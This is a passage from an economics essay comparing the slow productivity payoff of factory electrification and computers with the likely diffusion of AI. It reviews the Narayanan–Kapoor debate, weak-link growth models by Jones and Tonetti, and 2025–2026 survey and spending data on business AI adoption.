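The same arithmetic suggests that old plant was only part of the problem. According to figures in Devine, American manufacturers had more than three times as much capital in 1919 as in 1899, counting stocks of goods as well as buildings and machines. At least two-thirds of the 1919 total was therefore less than 20 years old. At that rate of growth, with 5 per cent of old plant replaced each year, half of all plant would have been built since 1899 by about 1906. Yet in 1909 electricity drove only a quarter of factory machinery, measured by power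 capacity. Most of the new plant did not make full use of electricity.

### What new factories were waiting for

One reason was that factories lacked cheap power. In 1909, they generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, which many small firms could not afford to do. By 1919, they bought the electricity for 57 per cent of it from utilities. Alternating current had made it economical to send power over long distances, and steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper to run. David and Wright find that electrification sped up markedly only after 1914–17, when utilities' rates fell substantially relative to other prices.

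While transmission lines were scarce, location affected which factories electrified. Damron found that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, but those 30 to 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than factories farther off. Corporations also electrified more often than partnerships or individual owners, mainly because they had more capital.

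A change in regulation helped bring down the price of electricity. Town and city governments had controlled utilities, which suited small local networks. David and Wright describe how utilities largely escaped that control and came under state regulation instead. Investors then funded holding companies that ran regional networks, which could spread the cost of a large power station over many more customers.

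Manufacturers also needed machines that suited motors. In 1901 toolmakers still generally built their machines for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their products for unit drive, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and reliable, but their speed was hard to vary. This problem eased partly because factories began to use more specialised machines, which did one job and needed only a narrow range of speeds.

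People had to learn what electricity was good for. In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines. They sensibly objected that it required much more motor capacity, but they were judging it mainly as a way to supply power. It took experience to see that its effect on factory layout mattered more. Even in 1926, an engineer at General Electric thought it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing the details of a factory's operations. Some utilities tried to speed up the learning. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and installed them free of charge.

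Better management could raise productivity without better motors. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives the example of the Ford Motor Company in the early 1920s. Henry Ford took control of mines, ships and railways to manage the flow of materials outside his factories as closely as inside them. In five years he cut the time between mining the ore and finishing the car from 14 days to 3.4, and eliminated more than $200 million of inventory. Electric power suited this kind of production, but it does not explain the whole improvement.

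### The favourable conditions of the 1920s

Some of the timing had little to do with electricity. As the previous section described, mass immigration ended and industrial wages rose sharply, which made labour-saving factory layouts more valuable. David and Wright add that a breakdown in one part of an electrified plant could disrupt the rest, so employers had more reason to want reliable workers who stayed for years.

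David and Wright also credit a good climate for investment, which let firms build fully electric plants. Yet in Devine's figures, American manufacturers' capital grew by only about 8 per cent from 1919 to 1929, while their output grew by 64 per cent. Both can be true if firms spent mostly on replacing old plant and the new plant needed less capital for the same output. Capital did fall relative to output in 15 of 17 industry groups in the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909.

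If immigration had resumed after the war, the surge might have been smaller or later. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, calls such transitions "contingent, path-dependent", and the 1920s illustrate this well. Electricity's lag of about 40 years comes from one country and could easily have been different.

### Did computers have the same problem?

Firms could install computers without putting up new buildings, so if old buildings had been the main obstacle to electrification, firms should have gained from computers quickly.

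The economists Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that firms gained most from computers if they also reorganised their work. The benefits took several years to appear, which the three economists attribute to the difficulty of developing new processes, according to Agrawal and colleagues. Measured productivity can even fall in the meantime, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. Reorganising may not fully explain the gains, because well-managed firms may be better both at reorganising and at using computers, but the pattern resembles what happened in electrified factories.

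Agrawal and colleagues also describe a study of American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health-IT workers were more likely to cut their costs, though this took several years. Six years after adoption, hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and had seen little benefit. Finding people who knew how to make the software work was much harder than buying it.

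Simple uses of a technology can spread much faster than demanding ones. Among nearly 87,000 American business establishments in 2000, those in small towns and rural areas were somewhat more likely than those in big cities to use email and web browsing, but less likely to use software that ran a firm's internal operations. Email took little expertise and was most useful to businesses far from their customers and suppliers, while the internal software required a firm to change how it worked.

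### Were there early gains that national figures missed?

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) challenges the standard account using census data on American manufacturing from 1890 to 1940, broken down by industry and county. Some industries had always needed more power than others, and hydroelectric plants made electricity cheaper nearby. So if cheap electricity raised productivity, the productivity of power-intensive industries should have grown more relative to other industries in counties near a hydroelectric plant than in counties farther away.

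Gains appeared early near power plants. By 1900, being within 70 kilometres of a plant had raised output per worker in a power-intensive industry by about 4 per cent relative to an industry that needed little power. By 1920 the gain was about 11 per cent, and it stayed there until 1940. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries across the whole country, ignoring location, they found gains only in 1930.

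They conclude that the main obstacle was the price and supply of power, and that reorganising production was easier than historians had thought. Factories changed their mix of workers within about ten years of getting cheap electricity. Inventors also responded early, with about a tenth of manufacturing patents mentioning electricity by 1895.

The evidence for gains as early as 1900 is inconclusive. Fiszbein and colleagues located the hydroelectric plants mainly from a 1912 map, which may include some that did not exist in 1900. When they used only counties that had a plant in 1900, the results were much noisier, with clear gains only by 1920. The early gains were also small compared with the surge of the 1920s. Unit drive was still rare in 1900, so manufacturers had probably not yet made the larger gains that came from redesigning whole factories.

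These findings suggest that a factory with cheap power could benefit within about a decade, and that national averages did not show this because most factories lacked cheap power. Someone with the right local figures might have detected electricity's effect 20 years before it appeared in the national statistics. The productivity lag as defined here is unchanged, because national productivity growth still rose only after 1919.

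Some of the change would not have shown up even in local productivity figures. Fiszbein and colleagues found that, where firms were small, cheap electricity greatly increased output and employment but had no significant effect on output per worker until 1940.

### The causes of delay

The evidence is strongest for the supply of power, which both Damron and Fiszbein and colleagues support with local data. It is harder to say how many years each cause added, because they overlapped. A manufacturer might have been waiting for cheap power and for an old steam engine to wear out at the same time, and removing one obstacle would not have helped much while the other remained. These are the causes to check against AI:

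1. Owners had old plant that still worked and was not worth scrapping.
2. Electric power was expensive or unavailable in most places until utilities had built large stations and long transmission lines.
3. Motors needed other inventions to be fully useful, especially machines designed to work with them.
4. The largest gains required firms to reorganise production, which took time and experiment.
5. Engineers, managers and workers had to learn new skills, and experienced people were scarce.
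6. Many smaller firms could not raise the money to convert.
7. Local regulation held back the regional networks that made power cheap.
8. Labour was cheap until mass immigration ended, so firms had less reason to save it.

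## Do the causes of past delays apply to AI?

Some causes of past delays don't apply to AI, since nobody has to rebuild an office to use a chatbot. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. They accept that AI is easy to obtain and may even improve very fast, but argue that it will take decades to transform the economy because people, firms and laws have to change first.

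### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies build products with it; people start to use the products; and eventually organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods does little to speed up the later stages. In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, published later in 2025, they add that their forecast does not depend on AI research slowing down. They think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

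Turning a model into a product takes work, partly because a model that passes a test may be unreliable in a real job. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and lawyers spend much of their time on work that is harder to grade, such as preparing filings. A product also needs ordinary software around the model, which can run to a million lines of code in systems that recommend posts on social media.

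Users wait for proof before adopting a technology whose mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. They also describe a tool that the health-software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

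Elsewhere the limit is how fast people change their habits. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so each organisation may have to work out for itself how to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Institutions can be even slower to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

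AI also has to learn from being used. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers had to limit crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many valuable uses to be more like driving than chess. Gaining new knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies limit the speed of those experiments.

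Electricity is their main historical example, and they follow David's account of it. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that the main obstacle was a lack of cheap power, electricity is weaker evidence that reorganisation takes decades.

### What AI does not have to wait for

Electric power could not spread until transmission lines were built. AI arrives over the internet, on computers and phones that firms already own, and an employee can start using it without the firm scrapping any equipment. Existing equipment is therefore a much smaller obstacle to adopting AI in offices than it was to electrifying factories.

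This obstacle remains where AI needs robots or new machinery. Even the AI Futures Project, which forecasts extremely fast AI progress, partly accepts this. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander acknowledges that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially if factories need refitting, but doesn't think they are insurmountable. Old software can be an obstacle too. A bank whose records sit in a 40-year-old system may find it cheaper to keep the system than to replace it with one that AI can use easily.

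AI is also getting cheaper faster than electricity ever did. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The relative price of electricity fell about tenfold over the whole twentieth century.

The effect on a firm's costs depends on what else it has to pay for. Suppose a piece of work needs £10 of AI and £90 of staff time to prepare the task and check the result. After a year of 13-fold price decline, the AI costs 77p and the total has fallen from £100 to £90.77. A second year of the same decline saves only another 71p, because nearly all of the remaining cost is staff time. Cheaper AI makes more difference to work that needs a lot of it, such as having hundreds of agents check every transaction in a company's accounts. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using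 software as it goes.) Epoch AI's figure is also for a fixed level of ability, so a firm that always buys the newest model may see its bill rise.

Jovanovic and Rousseau suggested that rapidly falling prices may have slowed the spread of computers, because buyers gained by waiting. This is less of a problem for AI, because most businesses rent it by the month or pay per use. Renting also helps small firms of the kind that could not afford to convert a factory to electricity. But firms cannot so easily rent the complementary investment, such as the hours their own staff spend changing how they work.

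Shortages of electricity and data centres could still slow the spread of AI. Baily and colleagues list AI's enormous energy requirements among the possible obstacles to a productivity boom. If firms want much more AI than the world's data centres can supply, prices may stop falling, and some users will have to wait for new data centres and power lines, much as manufacturers once waited for the grid.

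Cheap labour reduced the incentive to electrify before the First World War. It is less of an obstacle to AI in rich countries today, because wages are high and AI gets cheaper each year. The incentive to adopt AI is weaker in countries where office workers earn little, and it could weaken in rich countries too if AI put many people out of work and wages fell.

### Can AI help to install itself?

AI can write software, whereas an electric motor could not design the machine tools it needed. Of the stages Narayanan and Kapoor describe, product development has changed most since their essay appeared. In early 2025 they judged that AI had a modest effect on real software engineering. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of their essay, reports that by 2026 some companies wrote very little code by hand. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which writes about 90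 per cent of its own code.

Narayanan and Kapoor have partly acknowledged this change. In May 2026 Google reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and several colleagues criticised the report in the pair's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They objected that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A million lines of supporting code is therefore less of a barrier than it was when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay.

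To install AI, a firm has to connect it to its software, find out how the work is really done, and decide who will check the results. An AI agent could interview the staff, but it could not make the sales and finance departments agree on a new procedure. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their guide that OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. In 2025, at least, installing AI well still required scarce human experts, as installing electronic medical records had in American hospitals.

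Alexander thinks AI needs less of this work than other software because it is so general and in some ways resembles a person. A lawyer can consult it the way he would consult a paralegal. The argument is stronger if AI can replace a whole remote worker. A firm already knows how to give a new colleague an email account, a manager and a list of tasks, so it might add AI workers with little redesign.

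That would resemble the first use of electric motors, in factories that kept their drive shafts. Those motors saved little because energy was a tiny part of a factory's costs. Wages are a much larger cost, at about two-thirds of GDP according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Simply replacing workers with AI could therefore save far more than installing those motors did, even if the largest gains still come later from redesigning the whole firm.

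New firms can skip the conversion. Someone who starts an accounting firm today can design it around AI. But new firms still have to win customers from the old ones. If new firms start with 1 per cent of an industry's sales and double their share every two years, they need about 11 years to reach half, or less than six if they double it every year. They could grow quickly in online services, where customers can switch in an afternoon, but more slowly in banking or medicine, where they need licences and a reputation.

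### Do cautious users or bold ones set the pace?

Alexander mainly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from hospitals and courts covers the most cautious users, whereas the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors began consulting ChatGPT on their own while hospitals struggled with sepsis software. Alexander cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

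Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of users does not show how much they use AI. The distinction matters for productivity. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan may well give better care, but she probably sees about as many patients as before. For her to see more, the hospital would have to change its appointments and staffing, and hospitals are among the cautious users of AI.

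Boldness can also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped determine which self-driving car companies succeeded. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. In fields where a regulator can take away a licence, the boldest users may set the pace of adoption only until a serious accident. Much office work has no such regulator, so Alexander's argument is more persuasive there.

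He also disputes how long AI must spend learning from experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how much data current AI requires, and better AI may need less. This is a good argument about driving, but it is weaker for experiments that are inherently slow. AI that learns more from each trial could develop a drug with fewer trials, but the last trial may still have to follow patients for five years to see whether the drug prevents heart attacks.

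Regulation seems at least as large an obstacle for AI as it was for electricity. Town and city governments unintentionally delayed regional power networks, while the EU's AI Act deliberately sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Governments can also remove such obstacles, as American states did when they took over utility regulation, but nobody can infer from AI's abilities when they will.

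### The steps that AI leaves behind

Even instant adoption might raise output less than AI's abilities suggest. Suppose an insurance worker needs ten hours for each large claim, eight for paperwork and two for a visit to the damaged building. If AI does the paperwork instantly, she can handle five claims in the time that one used to take. A better AI that does only the paperwork can't raise that number, because the visits now take up all her time.

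More generally, if AI takes over a share *p* of the time a job requires and does that part *k* times as fast,

output per hour rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If *p* is 80 per cent and AI is ten times as fast, the factor is 3.6. It can never exceed five, however fast AI becomes. If the insurance worker also has to spend an hour checking the paperwork for each claim, the factor falls from 3.6 to 3.3.

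The steps that still need a person limit how much AI can raise output, and this limit rises as AI takes over those steps. Suppose an insurance adjuster spends ten hours on each claim, including a two-hour visit to the building, and AI now does everything except the visit. She can handle five claims in the time one used to take. If a drone cuts the visit to one hour, she can handle ten, so automating another tenth of the original job doubles her output. If AI does the whole visit, the number of claims is no longer limited by her time but by something else, such as how many buildings are damaged. A series of improvements to AI can therefore have little effect on a job until one of them removes the last human step.

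The economist Charles Jones calls such steps "weak links." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. He expects growth to accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

With his colleague Christopher Tonetti, Jones has estimated how much this matters for a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti imagine that some set of tasks, which now accounts for a share *s* of GDP, becomes infinitely productive while the output of all other tasks stays the same. Then

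new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

The symbol *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels for each body. At one or above, unlimited output of a single task would make GDP unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The table shows how much GDP would rise if AI perfectly automated either software or all cognitive work, meaning work someone could do remotely on a computer.

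| *σ* | Software (2 per cent of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0.9 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.75 | 6 per cent | 238 per cent |

The GDP gains from automating cognitive work are surprisingly small at low values of *σ*, partly because the calculation holds other tasks fixed and assumes that the workers AI replaces do nothing else. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks, and were as good at them as the people already there, the output of those tasks would rise by half. At a *σ* of 0.3, GDP would then rise by nearly 80 per cent instead of 19. An accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the true figure is probably between the two and would rise as people retrained.

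Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth in a model where automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. This happens in the model when AI automates the last weak links, though no real economy could grow infinitely fast.

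In the slower simulation, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether AI will eventually automate every task or 3 per cent of tasks will always need people. Growth then explodes in the first case and slows in the second. If the model is right, economists could not tell from several decades of growth figures which case they were in.

The estimates behind these simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how quickly American industries had automated their tasks, a method they call "heroic." Their main result is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they perform. If ChatGPT's automation rates were twice the true ones, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

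Others accept the weak-links argument but expect AI to remove the weak links sooner. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects earlier automation than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI Optimists Talk Past Each Other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

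The last weak link in a job can be hard to predict. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. In slides, Jones attributes this to the tasks radiologists do besides reading scans. Narayanan, in slides hosted by the World Bank, doubts that explanation, because the expected growth in radiology does not seem to depend on anything radiologists are known to do better than AI. Perhaps hospitals also want someone who can take responsibility for a diagnosis, in which case AI could perform every task in the job description and still not replace the radiologist.

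### AI as a method of invention

Electric motors needed specialised machines that took inventors decades to develop. AI could shorten this part of the delay if it helps people invent the things it needs, such as better robots. That help may also bring better AI sooner. Baily and colleagues compare generative AI to the microscope because the technology can help researchers observe, analyse, communicate and organise their work.

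However, some steps in research also hold up the rest. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts protein shapes far more accurately than earlier methods, but a company that uses it to find a drug still has to test the drug on patients. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential steps that are hard to improve can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the production of ideas.

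Earlier technologies also made research more productive. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Jones's observation that many of the great inventions since 1870 automated some of the work of producing new ideas, for example through better scientific instruments. Yet average income in the United States kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. Making research more productive is therefore not enough on its own to speed up growth, though AI might break this pattern because it can help with far more of the steps in research than a microscope can.

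### Is electricity the right comparison?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to comparing AI with earlier general-purpose technologies because those gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI imitates thinking itself. The essay suggests smartphones, search engines and social media as closer guides to how fast AI will spread, since they were adopted in years rather than decades. But Baily and colleagues point out that productivity has grown only modestly in the age of smartphones and cloud computing, so fast adoption does not guarantee fast growth.

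The critics are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of economic change than their titles suggest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that the two may be completely right about diffusion, and are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is "normal" in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees with them that AI will change the labour market slowly but disagrees about its dangers. They reply that the two arguments are separate, because someone who wants to misuse AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

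Alexander disagrees more deeply, because he expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that arguments based on today's systems no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that the obstacles lie outside AI, in institutions and the physical world, so better AI design cannot remove them. They decline to rebut him point by point because they think the two sides would mostly talk past each other. The history of past technologies cannot settle this dispute because none of them could negotiate with a customer or plan its own installation.

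If no breakthrough in AI's abilities should count against Narayanan and Kapoor's position, it is hard to know what would. The guide offers a partial answer. They are developing tests to show when agents have become capable enough to transform particular fields, and they say that passing those thresholds would put their argument under much more strain. Suppose agents became able to do most of an insurer's work. Narayanan and Kapoor would look right if insurers still operated in much the same way ten years later, and wrong if the industry changed within two or three years.

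The history of computers gives some support to each side. Computers were easy to install, but their productivity surge took a long time to arrive, which suggests that easy installation does not guarantee a short lag. However, AI may be able to help firms reorganise their work, which computers could not do. How much it can help is probably the largest uncertainty in any estimate of AI's productivity lag.

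The table compares AI with electricity, and adds two causes of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

| Cause of delay | For AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old plant that still works | Weaker in offices, unchanged in physical work | AI runs on existing computers, but robots may need new buildings and machinery |
| Expensive or unavailable power | Weaker | Prices are falling about 13-fold a year, though data centres could run short |
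| Need for other inventions | Weaker for software, unknown for robots | AI can write much of the software it needs |
| Need to reorganise work | Unknown | AI may replace whole workers or help with the redesign, but firms still have to agree to change |
| Scarce skills | Weaker for simple uses, unknown for demanding ones | Anyone can ask a question in ordinary language, but in 2025 large customers still needed expert help |
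| Lack of money in small firms | Weaker | Firms can rent AI, though they still pay for staff time |
| Regulation | Unchanged | Licences and safety laws still limit use in fields such as medicine and transport |
| Cheap labour | Weaker in rich countries | Wages are high and AI keeps getting cheaper |
| Waiting for proof of safety | Unchanged where mistakes are dangerous | Hospitals and regulators need evidence from real use |
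| Learning from real use | Unknown | AI may come to need less data, but some experiments are slow in themselves |

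## How far has AI spread, and what do the statistics show so far?

In late 2025, surveys put AI adoption in the United States at 18, 41, 54 and 78 per cent. The figures differ partly because the surveys measure different things, and all of them include people or firms that use AI very little. American productivity is growing faster than its average rate since 2010, but the faster growth began before many firms had adopted AI.

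### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7 per cent of them said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the share was about 10 per cent. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent, mostly because of the new question. A furniture maker whose staff used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no in October and yes in December. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, finds that reported adoption was 159 per cent higher under the new question in manufacturing, but only 47 per cent in professional services.

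AI adoption among American firms has kept rising. It was between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 for each size of firm. The rate was 41 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24 per cent for those with fewer than 50. About 95 per cent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, so the national average was about 23 per cent. The rate in the latest survey was probably a little higher, because the average covers about three months.

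Later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. On 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau started asking firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". The Bureau explains on the form that this is the new name for AI, but a firm that uses a chatbot to write invoices may still hesitate to call it superintelligence.

Firms have become better at predicting their own adoption. TechInformed describes a government working paper that compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14 per cent. At the end of 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21 per cent were.

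### Why do other measures give higher figures?

The share of firms that use AI can differ widely from the share of workers employed at those firms, because large firms are rare but employ most workers. In America, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms and employ 56 per cent of workers. If a town had 99 shops with two employees each and one factory with 200, and only the factory used AI, 1 per cent of the town's firms would have adopted it, but about half of its workers would be at a firm that had.

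Allen's figure of 78 per cent, from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, is weighted by employment in this way. Allen thinks differences in who is counted explain much of the gap with the Census figure. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 per cent, which leaves a gap of 46 percentage points. The executives may count small trials that Census respondents would ignore, or feel some pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

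*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combines the Atlanta survey with similar ones in Britain, Germany and Australia, covering nearly 6,000 executives, and reports that 69 per cent of firms use AI. The figure ranges from 59 per cent in Australia to 78 per cent in the United States, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Allen describes the American figure as weighted by employment, so it is closer to the share of workers whose firms use some AI than to the share of firms that do.

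For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults under 65 every three months. In May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 41 per cent in November 2025, and 62 per cent of all adults under 65 used it for some purpose.

The November figure is hard to reconcile with the Census. If 32 per cent of workers were at firms that used AI, and 41 per cent of workers used it, then at least 9 per cent of workers were using AI at firms that reported none. The two surveys cover slightly different groups of workers, but some workers probably did use AI at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found workers using AI at firms that had not formally adopted it.

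Payment records don't depend on what people remember or admit. Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. By this measure, adoption was 55.9 per cent in September 2026 (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*) and 56.8 per cent in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the September figure as more than half of all businesses, but the figure covers only Ramp's customers, so the Census figure is a better guide to American business as a whole. Ramp may also undercount AI use among its own customers, because it cannot see free tools or AI features inside other software.

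| Source | Date | What it counts | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | September 2023 | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7 |
| Census Bureau | Late 2025 | The same | About 10 |
| Census Bureau | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms using AI in any business function | 18 |
| Census Bureau | The same | The same, weighted by employment | 32 |
| Census Bureau, from Willison's averages | July to October 2026 | Firms using AI in any business function | About 23 |
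| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 45 |
| Ramp | October 2026 | Ramp customers paying for AI | 56.8 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms using AI, according to executives in four countries | 69 |

Surveys of the same kind can also give different results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) tracks three surveys of American workers. Two show continued growth in the use of generative AI at work, and the third shows a recent fall.

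### Is AI spreading faster than computers did?

In August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years, and the personal computer 20 per cent after three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the published version of that research by Bick, Blandin and Deming, finds that generative AI has spread faster than computers at work. Its lead over both computers and the internet is even wider when use at home is also counted.

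These comparisons start from each technology's first mass-market product, which for the personal computer was in 1981. As with electricity, other starting dates are possible, but AI is still faster if we start with the invention of the personal computer in 1973 and of the transformer in 2017. By that count, computers took 11 years to reach 20 per cent adoption, and AI took seven to reach nearly 40 per cent.

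But AI had an easier start, because computers and the internet were already widespread. The speed of its spread so far is therefore weak evidence that firms will reorganise quickly.

### How much do people use it?

Bick and colleagues give a simple formula for how AI's use adds to productivity:

gain in output = sum over all tasks of (*ω* × *a* × *g*)

Here *ω* is the task's share of all work, *a* is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and *g* is how much more productive AI makes them at it. Suppose writing reports takes up 5 per cent of all work, half of the people who write reports use AI to do so, and it makes them 20 per cent more productive at it. The economy gains 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 per cent. A survey of only whether people use AI at all doesn't measure which tasks they use it for, how much of all work those tasks take up, or how much more productive it makes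 them.

To estimate *a*, Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they used AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers use AI for something, but no task has an adoption rate above 70 per cent, and only about 3 per cent of tasks are above 50 per cent. Adoption ranges from 87 per cent among computer research scientists to 5 per cent among animal caretakers. Receptionists are also near the bottom, at 8 per cent, even though office work like theirs tends to score highly in predictions of what AI could do.

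Most users also spend little time on AI. Bick and colleagues found that people who use AI at work have averaged about the same number of hours a week with it since November 2024, so use at work has grown mainly because more people have started. According to Allen, 12 per cent of workers in November 2025 had used it every day of the previous week. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' surveys averaged 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Executives are an unusual group, though, and the programmers they employ may use AI all day.

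Tabarrok reports that 64 per cent of the firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it. About 15 per cent had trained staff, another 15 per cent had built new workflows, and just over 1 per cent had hired anyone with AI skills. If the history of electricity is a guide, most of these firms are at the same stage as the early factories that replaced their steam engines with electric motors but did not change how they worked.

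A few firms use AI very heavily. Kharazian reports that the median Ramp customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, roughly the price of one cheap subscription. The typical firm in the top 1 per cent spent $10,200 per employee per month. These top firms, mostly in technology, finance and technical services, account for 80 per cent of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

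Hours of use may be a poor measure now that agents can work alone. A programmer can spend a minute giving an agent a task that keeps it busy all afternoon. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tested whether agents were working around the clock by looking at when businesses use tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. If use were spread evenly over the week, Sunday's share would be 14 per cent. It was 9.8 per cent in late 2025 and fell to 6.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions.

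Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The figures are better evidence that employees start this use than that they supervise it, because they would look the same whether an employee watched an agent constantly or started it on Tuesday morning and ignored it until Wednesday. The fall in Sunday's share could also come from ordinary offices adopting AI, since their staff rarely work on Sundays.

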